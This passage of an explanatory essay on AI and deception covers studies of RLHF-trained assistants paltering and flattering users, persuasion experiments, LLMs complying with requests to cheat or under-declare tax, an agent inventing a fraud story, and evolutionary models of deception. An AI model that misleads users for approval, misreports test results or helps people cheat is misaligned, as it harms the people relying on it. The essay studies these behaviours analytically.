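| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Training seems to have affected the assistant's beliefs much less than its tendency to report them. After training, more than 80% of its responses got a perfect rating. All four kinds of bullshit became more common, with paltering increasing most. The estimated harm paltering did to customers' decisions also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's own scale, while the harm from an unverified claim stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

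These models were small, and the shop was designed to make honesty conflict with satisfaction, so the percentages don't measure how often current products mislead people. Training on human feedback also doesn't always make models more misleading. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had a higher misalignment score than the untrained version in the house task (0.49 against 0.37) but a much lower one in the nutrition task (0.13 against 0.44). This result and Wen and colleagues' experiment on rewarding correctness suggest that the problem is rewarding approval when people can't check what they are approving.

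### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. They measured persuasion as the difference in agreement with a policy, on a 100-point scale, between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who hadn't. They also assessed 466,769 claims the models made and rated 81% of them accurate.

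Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. Other changes show a less consistent relationship between persuasion and accuracy.

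| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up information, instead of only to supply it | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

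False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, and once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

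A later study from the same group, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their topics, did research and could win £1,000. Speed and volume appear to explain much of the advantage. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

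None of this shows that the people involved were deceived. Someone who gives money after hearing true and relevant facts about a charity has been persuaded for good reasons. People often disagree about whether a policy deserves support, so there may be no fact against which to measure a listener's error. Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' opinions and the accuracy of the models' claims, but not which claims participants believed. A participant might have doubted an invented statistic and been convinced by a genuine one. Researchers could find out by asking participants factual questions after the conversation.

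### Simulated listeners and uncertain facts

Abdulhai and colleagues' score depends heavily on the simulated listener, as one of their examples shows. A nutritionist tells a patient that exercise is one of the best ways to boost energy, and that cutting out all carbohydrates can cause a short-term loss of energy. The patient starts with correct beliefs about all five claims in the task and ends with two errors, which gives a score of 0.33. The researchers call the nutritionist moderately deceptive.

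One of the errors is that the patient no longer believes exercise helps, although the nutritionist said it does. The patient had said they didn't want to exercise, so the model estimating their beliefs may have recorded this preference as a belief. The other error concerns carbohydrates. The researchers had stipulated that cutting them out boosts energy in this dialogue, so fairly sensible advice counted as misleading. Outside a simulation, the facts may be disputed, and who counts as a deceiver can then depend on which answer is used as the reference.

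The study also recorded each belief as either true or false, so a user whose confidence in a false claim rose from 0.7 to 0.9 would seem not to have changed. Real users can report probabilities, but asking them about a claim before the conversation may make them pay more attention to it. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning only some people to have the conversation and questioning both groups only at the end.

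### Measuring the selective advert

Abdulhai and colleagues give an example similar to the selective advert. A customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the agent talks about its "vibrant, responsive panel". A judging model found nothing deceptive in any of the agent's messages, but checking the customer's beliefs revealed the deception. The customer thought the laptop had all five of the features in question, when it had only two.

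Adding up errors over several features can hide the problem again. Suppose an advert for the phone whose screen tends to fail raises the customer's probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 for a good camera, from 0.5 to 0.9 for a long battery life, and from 0.80 to 0.94 for a reliable screen. The first two claims are true and the third is false. The total error falls from 1.8 to 1.14, so by this measure the advert informed the customer, even though the error about the screen rises by 0.14. If the screen would decide the purchase, researchers should score it separately.

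The more cynical customer, who expects assistants never to mention defects, stays at 0.80 throughout, so the score is zero. Any measure of change misses false beliefs that the speaker leaves in place. Abdulhai and colleagues present a charity conversation with a positive score as evidence that their score does detect omissions. The charity worker never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children, but the donor already believed that it had, so the omission added nothing to the score. The score was positive because of two new errors in the donor's beliefs, one of which was doubt about a community kitchen that the worker had promoted throughout.

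Sobel uses a better comparison, between what the receiver believes and what they would have believed after a different message. Researchers could show some customers the advert and others the same advert with a sentence about the screen. If the customers who read the extra sentence put the probability of a reliable screen at 0.10, the omission left the trusting customer 0.84 further from the truth and the cynical one 0.70 further. Someone still has to judge whether the advert should have included that sentence.

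The Bullshit Index would give the advert a low score, because everything the assistant asserts matches its beliefs. A judge who knew about the screen could label the advert as paltering, and Liang and colleagues found that such labels predict worse decisions. They also told assistants to serve both a user and a company with different interests, which is the usual position of a sales assistant. This increased all four kinds of bullshit.

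### Measuring the flattering answer

The user whose belief about the loan moved from 0.5 to 0.8 was unsure to begin with, but many people who ask a chatbot to check their work already think it is right. If the chatbot's agreement moves a user from 0.95 to 0.97, the misalignment is only 0.02, even if the mistake is about to cost them thousands of pounds. If a frank answer would have lowered their belief to 0.10, the flattering answer left them 0.87 further from the truth than the frank one would have.

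The Bullshit Index works better here than for the advert, if the chatbot can do the arithmetic. If the chatbot approves calculations whenever the user seems hopeful, and hopeful users are right no more often than others, its verdicts will barely correlate with its beliefs and the index will be close to 1. A chatbot that approved every calculation would be worse, but the index would be undefined for it.

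Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether a system misleads them, because users who want agreement may be pleased to get it. Their reports of what they believe may also be unreliable if they are reluctant to admit doubt. Their actions, such as signing a loan or paying for a second check, would be more informative. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging systems by whether people rely on them appropriately rather than by whether people approve of them. Suppose researchers give users 100 correct calculations and 100 wrong ones. Users accept 95 of the correct ones and 85 of the wrong ones from a flattering chatbot, but 90 and 20 from a franker one. The flattering chatbot might still get higher ratings, and a developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding the behavior that led users to accept 65 more wrong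 calculations.

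## Who is the deceiver when a person uses AI to mislead others?

Measures such as belief misalignment assume one speaker and one listener, but the cloned-voice fraud has more parties. A fraudster decides what the call should achieve, a voice model produces the sound, a phone company carries it, and a woman comes to believe that her son is in trouble.

| Party | Believes | Intends | Gains or loses |
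|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster (the instructor) | The son is safe and his mother doesn't know it | To make her think he needs money, so that she sends some | Gains the money |
| Voice model | Probably nothing about the son or the call | Probably nothing | Neither |
| Company that supplies the model | Some customers may misuse it | To sell voice software | Gains a fee |
| Phone company (the distributor) | Nothing about what the callers say | To connect calls | Gains the price of a call |
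| Mother (the victim) | Her son is speaking and has had an accident | To help him | Loses the money |

Only the fraudster fits the intentional definition, and the causal test of intention gives the same result. If the mother were going to send the fraudster the money anyway, he would have no reason to invent an accident. The voice model would turn the same text into the same sound and the phone company would connect the call whether or not she paid.

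Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition also identifies the fraudster as the deceiver. The fraudster made this particular message to fool the mother, so its purpose of misinforming her explains why it exists. The voice model exists for a broader reason, since developers train such models to sound like particular people, which is just as useful for audiobooks.

### Instructions that leave out the lie

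It is harder to say who the deceiver is if the fraudster leaves more of the choices to the AI. Suppose he gives an AI agent the family's phone number and social media pages and tells it to get as much money as it can. The agent invents the accident and picks the son's voice, and the fraudster never finds out what it said.

The logicians' formula for a lie applies to one particular sentence, and this fraudster has none in mind. A weaker condition would require only that he intend the mother to believe some falsehood or other. He probably meets that condition, since he can hardly expect a stranger to hand over her savings after an honest call, but someone running a legitimate business might not meet it.

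In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they can leave the details to a machine. Each of the 597 participants had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent per point reported. Reporting the true rolls would earn 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other groups instructed a simple program to report for them.

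| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose a set of example reports that were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

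In a second study, participants could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people not wanting to see themselves as dishonest. A dial lets them ask for more money without typing a false number. That fits the lower honesty with the dial than with the rules, but it doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people had to write the rules out, which the researchers had not expected. One possible reason is that participants write a rule only once, whereas to cheat when reporting in person they have to enter one false number after another.

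The 15% figure also calls for caution because it is close to what random choices would produce. Only the "maximize accuracy" setting counted as honest, so a participant who set the dial at random had a one in seven chance, about 14%, of being counted as honest. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers, but random settings would have raised those too. The figure is better evidence that such a dial produces false reports than of how many people wanted them.

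Strictly speaking, these experiments measure dishonesty rather than deception. The researchers had chosen the rolls, so a false report could not have misled them.

### Does a profit goal amount to intending the lie?

In the die-roll task, someone who turns the dial to maximum profit seems to intend the false reports. The program can't change the rolls, so misreporting them is a necessary means to earning more and therefore directly intended in Ashton's sense. The participant might have preferred to win 60 cents honestly, but that doesn't seem to rule out intent, since most fraudsters would presumably also be happy to get the money honestly.

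A shop manager who tells an AI sales assistant to maximise phone sales is in a different position, because the assistant could sell more phones honestly, for instance by matching customers with phones that suit them. The manager may not foresee that it will hide the faulty screen. If he learns this from complaints and leaves the goal unchanged, he knows that customers will almost certainly form false beliefs as a side effect, which is enough for oblique intent. If he never reads the complaints, he may have neither kind of intent, so a definition based on intention gives him a reason not to read them.

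Roff describes a similar case in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, in which a badly specified tax assistant leaves income off a return to reduce the bill. A taxpayer who checks the return carefully but misses the omission has made an honest mistake when they sign it, while one who signs without reading it is closer to bullshitting.

But vague wording can still reveal an intention. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant in the die-roll research who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The participant had little reason to add this except that it might increase the payment.

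### Machines as accomplices

In a later experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

Many human agents who were told to cheat as much as possible reported the true die rolls anyway, even though they earned a bonus for reporting the numbers the instructor wanted. By contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

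The researchers repeated the comparison with a task modelled on tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a "tax". This time people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

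Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, and a company that added it automatically would have to anticipate every kind of cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

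Even so, the comparison suggests what a fraudster gains by replacing people with software. Suppose a scheme needs three helpers who each decide independently whether to take part. All three will agree about 6% of the time if each agrees 40% of the time, but about 86% of the time if each agrees 95% of the time.

That calculation exaggerates the difference, because real fraudsters don't recruit at random. Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. People delegated selfish choices to other people before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment on sharing money in which people tended to choose the human agents who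 would give away the least.

### Automated campaigns and honest sharers

A definition of deception that requires intent can still apply to a fraudster who has software call 10,000 mothers, even if he doesn't know any of their names. Similarly, a forger intends whoever accepts his banknotes to think they are real, without knowing who that will be.

A deceiver is harder to identify when software selects the falsehood. Suppose a charity uses a system that writes appeals, sends ten versions to 1,000 people each, and keeps whichever raises the most money. Nine versions are honest and bring in about 20 donations each. The tenth falsely promises that a sponsor will double every gift, and brings in 50. The system then sends that version to everyone on the charity's list, though nobody at the charity has read it.

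No one at the charity intended donors to believe in the sponsor. The appeal is still deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's account if the system kept it because the false promise worked. But that doesn't establish who is responsible. The director set the goal, a manager approved the mailing list, and a supplier built a system that didn't check its claims. Each of them may have known too little to foresee the result.

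Whether someone who passes on a fake in good faith is a deceiver depends on the definition of deception. Suppose the fraudster leaves his plea as a voice message, and the mother forwards it to her brother, who sends money too. She believes the message, so she hasn't lied to her brother. She hasn't deceived him under Mahon's definition either, but she has under Chisholm and Feehan's, because she caused his false belief. The fraudster may never have thought about the brother, but he started the deception and gets the money. The mother's sincerity also makes the deception more effective, since her brother would probably have been more suspicious of a message from an unknown number.

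The mother is sincere, but someone who forwards a shocking recording of a politician without caring whether it is genuine is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, even if someone else made the recording.

### Banal deception

Sometimes a product's design invites a false impression, even though nobody decides to mislead the user in each conversation. In *Deceitful media*, the media scholar Simone Natale (2021) calls this *banal deception*. Voice assistants, for example, draw on familiar stereotypes and encourage people to project human qualities onto them. A designer may have chosen a friendly voice for its effect years ago, and every user since has heard it. Natale (2025) argues that such mechanisms can become so ordinary that people no longer distinguish them from the medium itself. He thinks they existed before digital media but are becoming more common as platforms and AI automate communication.

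In *Artificial intelligence and gullible humans*, Natale discusses the Twitter account of NASA's Perseverance rover, which posted in the first person as if the rover were reporting from Mars. A quite different example is Google Duplex, a phone-calling system that Google demonstrated in 2018. According to *The AI of the Beholder*, a review of Natale's book, the demonstration showed that Duplex could fool the people it called into thinking they were speaking to a human.

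One objection is that banal deception stretches the word "deception" too far, since by the same standard a cinema deceives its audience by showing still pictures quickly enough to look like movement. Sarkadi, for example, requires a deceiver who intends the false belief and has a further goal. Most people who followed the rover presumably knew that it didn't write its own posts, so it is hard to identify a false belief, let alone someone who intended one. Natale's book treats deception as the basis of all interaction between people and AI. If that is right, calling an AI product deceptive doesn't distinguish the rover's account from Duplex.

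The idea is still useful for cases where a design has real consequences but no single message looks like a lie. Suppose a company finds that more people renew their subscriptions when its companion chatbot says "I missed you", so it keeps the greeting. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the greeting is deceptive if it works because some users think the chatbot has feelings, but not if users know it has none and simply enjoy the greeting. The company could find out by asking users whether they think the chatbot missed them and comparing renewal rates between those who do and those who don't.

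### How EU law divides responsibility

The European Union's AI Act deals with deception mainly in two places. One is Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025 and bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

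A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to take someone's savings seems to meet all of these conditions. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour, because an effect is enough. This brings the article closer to a functional definition. But a developer whose chatbot had learned to flatter users might argue that nobody had used a deceptive technique "purposefully". Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

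In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It added bans on realistic AI-generated intimate material of identifiable people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

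A user breaks these bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A supplier breaks them if the system is intended for that purpose, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Article 5 has no matching rule for cloned voices, although companies that sell voice software can foresee fraud.

Article 50, on disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. Suppliers must make AI-generated content detectable by machine, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must do what.

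| Party | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Company that supplies the voice software | Mark the audio so that machines can detect it as artificial. If the software holds the conversation itself, design it to tell people that it is an AI system |
| Fraudster who regularly makes money from such calls | Disclose that the voice is artificial |
| Someone who clones a relative's voice for purely private use | None |
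| Phone company or online platform that only carries the content | None, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks and labels |
| Mother who forwards the message | None |

The fraudster's duty applies because the voice is a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission treats this as an objective test that doesn't depend on intention to deceive. The Commission also considers everyone who could reasonably be expected to see or hear the content, including children and elderly people who may be easier to mislead.

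The guidelines also partly address the problem of vague instructions, because they require suppliers to design AI agents that disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. An agent that did this could not pretend to be the woman's son, whatever the fraudster told it to achieve. Responsibility for campaigns depends on who controls the use of AI. A company that hires an advertising agency has no duty to label deep fakes if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI.

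A fraudster won't say that the voice is fake, so in practice the supplier's duty matters more. But the mother can't hear a machine-readable mark, so it would help her only if it survived the call and her phone or network checked for it and warned her.

Article 50 also deals mainly with where content came from and has little to do with whether it is true. In the false test report example, the coding assistant must identify itself as AI, which the user already knows. It could do so in the same message that wrongly reports that the tests passed.

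## When does deception spread through a population?

When a fraud works, other people may copy it. Whether deception becomes common depends partly on how much deceivers gain compared with honest people, which researchers study with *evolutionary games*. In these models, each agent in a population follows a strategy, such as "always tell the truth". The agents interact, earn points and tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. They can do this without theory of mind or any understanding of why a strategy works.

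In a common version of the copying rule, an agent with score P₁ compares itself with another whose score is P₂, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^((P₁ − P₂)/K)),

where K sets how much chance matters. If K is 0.1, an agent copies someone with the same score half the time, someone 0.1 points ahead 73% of the time, and someone 0.1 points behind 27% of the time.

*When Less is More* (2025) studies a simple game of this kind. A sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver believes the report or disbelieves it. The receiver wants to be right, and the sender wants the receiver to be wrong. If most senders are honest, most receivers come to believe them, and senders then do better by lying. Once lying is common, receivers do better by disbelieving, and a sender can then mislead them by telling the truth, as Donald could have done with the sceptical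 Ivan. In an infinitely large population, the shares of liars and believers rise and fall without settling.

*The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) found that when lies help the sender and hurt the receiver, most senders end up lying and most receivers end up disbelieving them. It also found that when lies are spiteful, hurting both sender and receiver, honesty and belief soon take over.

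### Tampering with what others remember

*Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) defines deception as an action or deliberate inaction that aims to create or maintain a false belief, and classifies deceptions by how they affect the flow of information. Some of the examples below come from *Going deep*, Kopp's account for general readers in Monash Lens.

| Type | What the deceiver does | Example |
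|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Hides the real message in noise | Flooding people with irrelevant posts |
| Corruption | Substitutes a false message that closely resembles a real one | A deepfake |
| Denial | Stops the victim from receiving information | Blocking a website |
| Subversion | Changes how the victim interprets information | Political spin |

Degradation and denial correspond to terms in Claude Shannon's formula for the most information a channel can carry,

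C = W × log₂(1 + S/N),

where W is the channel's bandwidth, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, the channel can carry 2 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Ten times as much noise reduces this to about 0.38. Denial reduces W to zero. Either method may leave the victim uncertain rather than mistaken, which doesn't fit the authors' own definition and is closer to what Chisholm and Feehan call negative deception.

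Kopp and colleagues simulated degradation and corruption in a population of 50 agents that play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Agents remember the last three moves made against them, but not who made them. Some agents always cooperate or always defect, and others react to what they remember. A "tit for tat" agent, for example, repeats the last move it saw. In each generation, the two lowest scorers die and two new agents replace them, with high scorers more likely to be parents.

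Before each game, deceivers give up a fixed amount of their payoff to alter the other agent's memory. Degradation replaces the remembered moves with random ones, while corruption changes every remembered defection to cooperation. The table shows what a defector would earn against a tit-for-tat agent, before subtracting that amount.

| Tit for tat remembers | No deception | Degradation | Corruption |
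|---|---|---|---|
| A defection | 1 | 3 on average | 5 |
| Cooperation | 5 | 3 on average | 5 |

In early test runs, degradation was unsustainable at costs above 0.2, whereas corruption could become established at costs up to about 0.9. This is probably partly because degradation backfires if the victim was going to cooperate anyway, but corruption doesn't.

Deceivers didn't do especially well themselves, but they did more damage than you would expect from their numbers. In the degradation experiment, plain defectors benefited from the confusion without the payoff penalty for deceiving, so they displaced deceivers as well as cooperators. Even a small, short-lived group of deceivers reduced cooperation across the population. With corruption, deceivers came in waves, and after each wave defectors dominated for many generations before cooperation recovered. When deceiving carried no payoff penalty,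 cooperation collapsed in just over 2,600 generations with degradation and just over 500 with corruption.

Kopp and colleagues' claim that the simulation accurately captures how populations respond to fake news seems too strong. They base it partly on how well equations for the spread of disease fit the simulation's waves, but many things rise quickly and then decline, so a good fit is weak evidence of a shared cause. Agents in the model don't send each other messages, and deception spreads only because deceivers have offspring. Victims also can't identify or punish deceivers, which removes an obvious defence.

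### Shared knowledge as a public good

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) added forms of policing to a model in which knowledge is a public good. In the underlying game, each of five players can put 1 point into a pool, which is tripled and divided equally among the five. If everyone contributes, each player gets back 3 points, a gain of 2. If one player keeps his point, everyone gets 2.4, so he gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4.

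Here, contributing to the pool stands for sharing true information. Defectors use what others share but contribute nothing. Deceivers contribute false information and look like cooperators. Loners stay out of the game for a small fixed payment. Punishers fine open defectors, but only interrogators can catch deceivers.

The model includes the cognitive load that was missing from the car-sale model. A deceiver's load is

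number of agents to convince × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill),

where trust is the proportion of the population that isn't openly defecting. Suppose that 30 of 100 agents are defectors, 20 are loners and 50 appear to cooperate. Trust is 0.7, so a deceiver with a skill of 0.5 has a load of 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5. If 15 of the defectors become deceivers, trust rises to 0.85 and the load falls to about 4.9, even though there are now 65 agents to convince.

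Sarkadi and colleagues base this on truth-default theory, according to which people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Undetected deceivers could well have this effect. But "trust" in this formula is a count of agents, not something any agent feels or believes, and it doesn't fall when a deceiver cheats someone.

The simulations used 100 agents, all defectors at the start. The table gives long-run averages over 1,000 runs in which agents always copied a better strategy. Pool punishers contribute in advance to a common system of punishment, while peer punishers act individually after each game. The remaining agents in each row were loners.

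| Strategies present, besides cooperators, defectors and loners | Cooperating | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher | 99% | 0% |
| Both kinds of punisher, and deceivers | 20% | 62% |
| Deceivers, interrogators and pool punishers | 19% | 59% |
| Deceivers, interrogators and peer punishers | 20% | 60% |
| Deceivers, and agents that interrogate and pool-punish | 13% | 60% |
| Deceivers, and agents that interrogate and peer-punish | 77% | 16% |

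Adding deceivers to the first population also brought back open defection. Deceivers made up 29% of the second population and open defectors 32%, although there had been almost no defectors before. Peer punishers had kept defection down, but they could do nothing about deceivers, and the punishers' share fell from over 99% to 14%. With few punishers left, open defection became profitable again.

Only the last arrangement restored cooperation. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised policing works better than centralised policing. Their examples include the reputation system of Silk Road, an online drug market, and WT.Social, a social network from Wikipedia's co-founder that encouraged users to remove material that broke its standards.

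The model's costs favour that conclusion. A pool punisher pays 0.7 points even with nobody to punish, but a peer punisher pays for each defector and so pays nothing once defectors disappear. Interrogators pay to check cooperators and deceivers but not each other, although in reality somebody would also have to check the fact-checkers. Once most agents both interrogate and peer-punish, as 74% did in the last population, they pay little for policing.

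The recovery was also fragile. When agents were slightly less likely to copy a better strategy, the last arrangement produced only 28% cooperation and 49% free-riding. Very skilled deceivers could also defeat it. Under the load formula, a deceiver with a skill of 1 has zero load however suspicious the population is, and also runs no risk of detection. Sarkadi and colleagues worry that future AI agents might approach this level of skill.

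They warn that unchecked deception could lead to a *tragedy of the digital commons*, an idea from Greco and Floridi (2004). In the original tragedy of the commons, each herder benefits from putting more animals on a shared pasture, until overgrazing ruins it for everyone. Reading doesn't use up shared information, but false information can pollute it. Sarkadi later described AI agents that exploit shared information while polluting it. The invented citation could cause a small amount of pollution if the student posted it in an online essay, where other people or AI systems might find and repeat it.

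The 2021 model represents the exploitation but not the pollution, because a false contribution has the same effect on the pool as no contribution. If four players share true information and the fifth shares something false, each player gets 2.4 points, the same as if the fifth had stayed silent. If the falsehood also cancelled out one true contribution, each would get only 1.8. A model of pollution would need to include such a loss, which might make deceivers look much worse than defectors.

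### Deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) introduced a simpler model, the Deceiver's Game. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) adapted it to study what happens when some agents never change their strategy.

There are three strategies. Deceivers try to create false beliefs, truth-tellers are honest and check nothing, and investigators are honest but pay to check what others say. Deceiving a truth-teller brings a benefit of 0.5, investigating costs 0.25, and deceiving costs an amount θ. Scores are relative, so one player's gain is always the other's loss, and two players with the same strategy both get zero. With no penalty for exposure, the scores are:

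- a deceiver gets 0.5 − θ from a truth-teller,
- a deceiver gets 0.25 − θ from an investigator, and
- a truth-teller gets 0.25 from an investigator, who has paid for an unnecessary check.

The cost of deception therefore determines who wins.

| Cost of deception (θ) | Deceiver's score against a truth-teller | Deceiver's score against an investigator | Truth-teller's score against an investigator | Result |
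|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.25 | Deceivers beat both others |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 | Each strategy beats one and loses to one |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.35 | +0.25 | Truth-tellers beat both others |

At a cost of 0.4, the game works like rock, paper, scissors. When deceivers are common, investigators multiply. Truth-tellers then do better than investigators, because they benefit from an honest population without bearing the cost of checking. Once truth-tellers are common, deceivers again have people to exploit. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* points to a similar result from signalling theory, that dishonesty can exist only where there is honesty.

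The three strategies do equally well when 50% of the population are deceivers, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are investigators. A deceiver, for example, gains 0.3 × 0.10 from truth-tellers and loses 0.2 × 0.15 to investigators, so its net gain is zero. The shares of the three strategies cycle around these values.

When the cost of deception, θ, is in the circular range between 0.25 and 0.5, raising it doesn't change the deceivers' share at the balance point. That share is the cost of investigation divided by the benefit of deception (0.25/0.5, or 50%). Raising θ from 0.3 to 0.45 increases truth-tellers from 10% to 40% of the population and reduces investigators from 40% to 10%. Halving the cost of investigation would halve the deceivers' share to 25%.

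This qualifies Kopp and colleagues' advice to raise the cost of deception. In the Deceiver's Game, a higher cost works only if it moves the population from one row of the table to another. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) found a related effect in a different model with circular competition. Deceivers could do better when deception was costly, and a better chance of identifying defectors didn't always help cooperators.

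AI could lower the costs of both deception and checking. If it cut the cost of deception from 0.4 to 0.1 while checking still cost 0.25, deceivers would beat everyone else. If the cost of checking also fell, to 0.05, the strategies would again beat one another in a circle, and only 10% of the population would deceive at the balance point. But 80% would be investigators, so most agents would still bear the cost of checking.

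### A penalty that works backwards

Song and colleagues also include a penalty for exposure, ε. It changes the deceiver's score against an investigator to

(0.25 − θ) × (1 − ε).

When deception costs less than investigation, a penalty reduces the deceiver's gain, as expected. At a deception cost of 0.1, a penalty of 0.8 cuts the gain from 0.15 to 0.03, though no penalty below 1 would eliminate it. At a deception cost of 0.4, however, the deceiver is already losing, and under the same formula the penalty reduces that loss.

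| Exposure penalty (ε) | Deceiver's score against an investigator | Deceivers at balance | Truth-tellers at balance | Investigators at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.4 | −0.09 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.8 | −0.03 | 66% | 8% | 26% |

In their simulations at this cost, a larger penalty shifted the population away from truth-telling and towards deception and investigation. Song and colleagues conclude that exposure penalties alone don't eliminate the cycle. But the same shift follows from the arithmetic, so the result probably reflects how they defined the penalty. If exposure instead took an extra 0.4 points from the deceiver, the score would be −0.55, and the balance would be about 28% deceivers, 61% truth-tellers and 11% investigators.

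The result is therefore weak evidence against real penalties. In the 2021 public goods model, a higher penalty for deception reduced the number of deceivers wherever interrogators could impose it. But penalties may not eliminate deception. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models a population with different social levels and finds that deception can survive very strong punishment in the upper and lower levels, though not in the middle.

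### What happens when some agents never change

An obvious response to deception is to add honest AI systems to a population. Song and colleagues test this by fixing a proportion of 900 agents as truth-tellers or investigators. These committed agents never copy anyone. The remaining agents are *adaptive*, meaning they can change strategy, and they can copy the committed agents.

They compare three networks. On a square lattice, each agent interacts with four neighbours. In a scale-free network, agents have about four links on average, but a few have many more. In a fully connected population, every agent interacts with every other agent. The cost of deception is 0.4, and there is no penalty for exposure. The table shows the largest effects they report.

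| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Resulting deception among adaptive agents | Committed investigators | Resulting truth-telling among adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | about 70% | 20% | about 80% |

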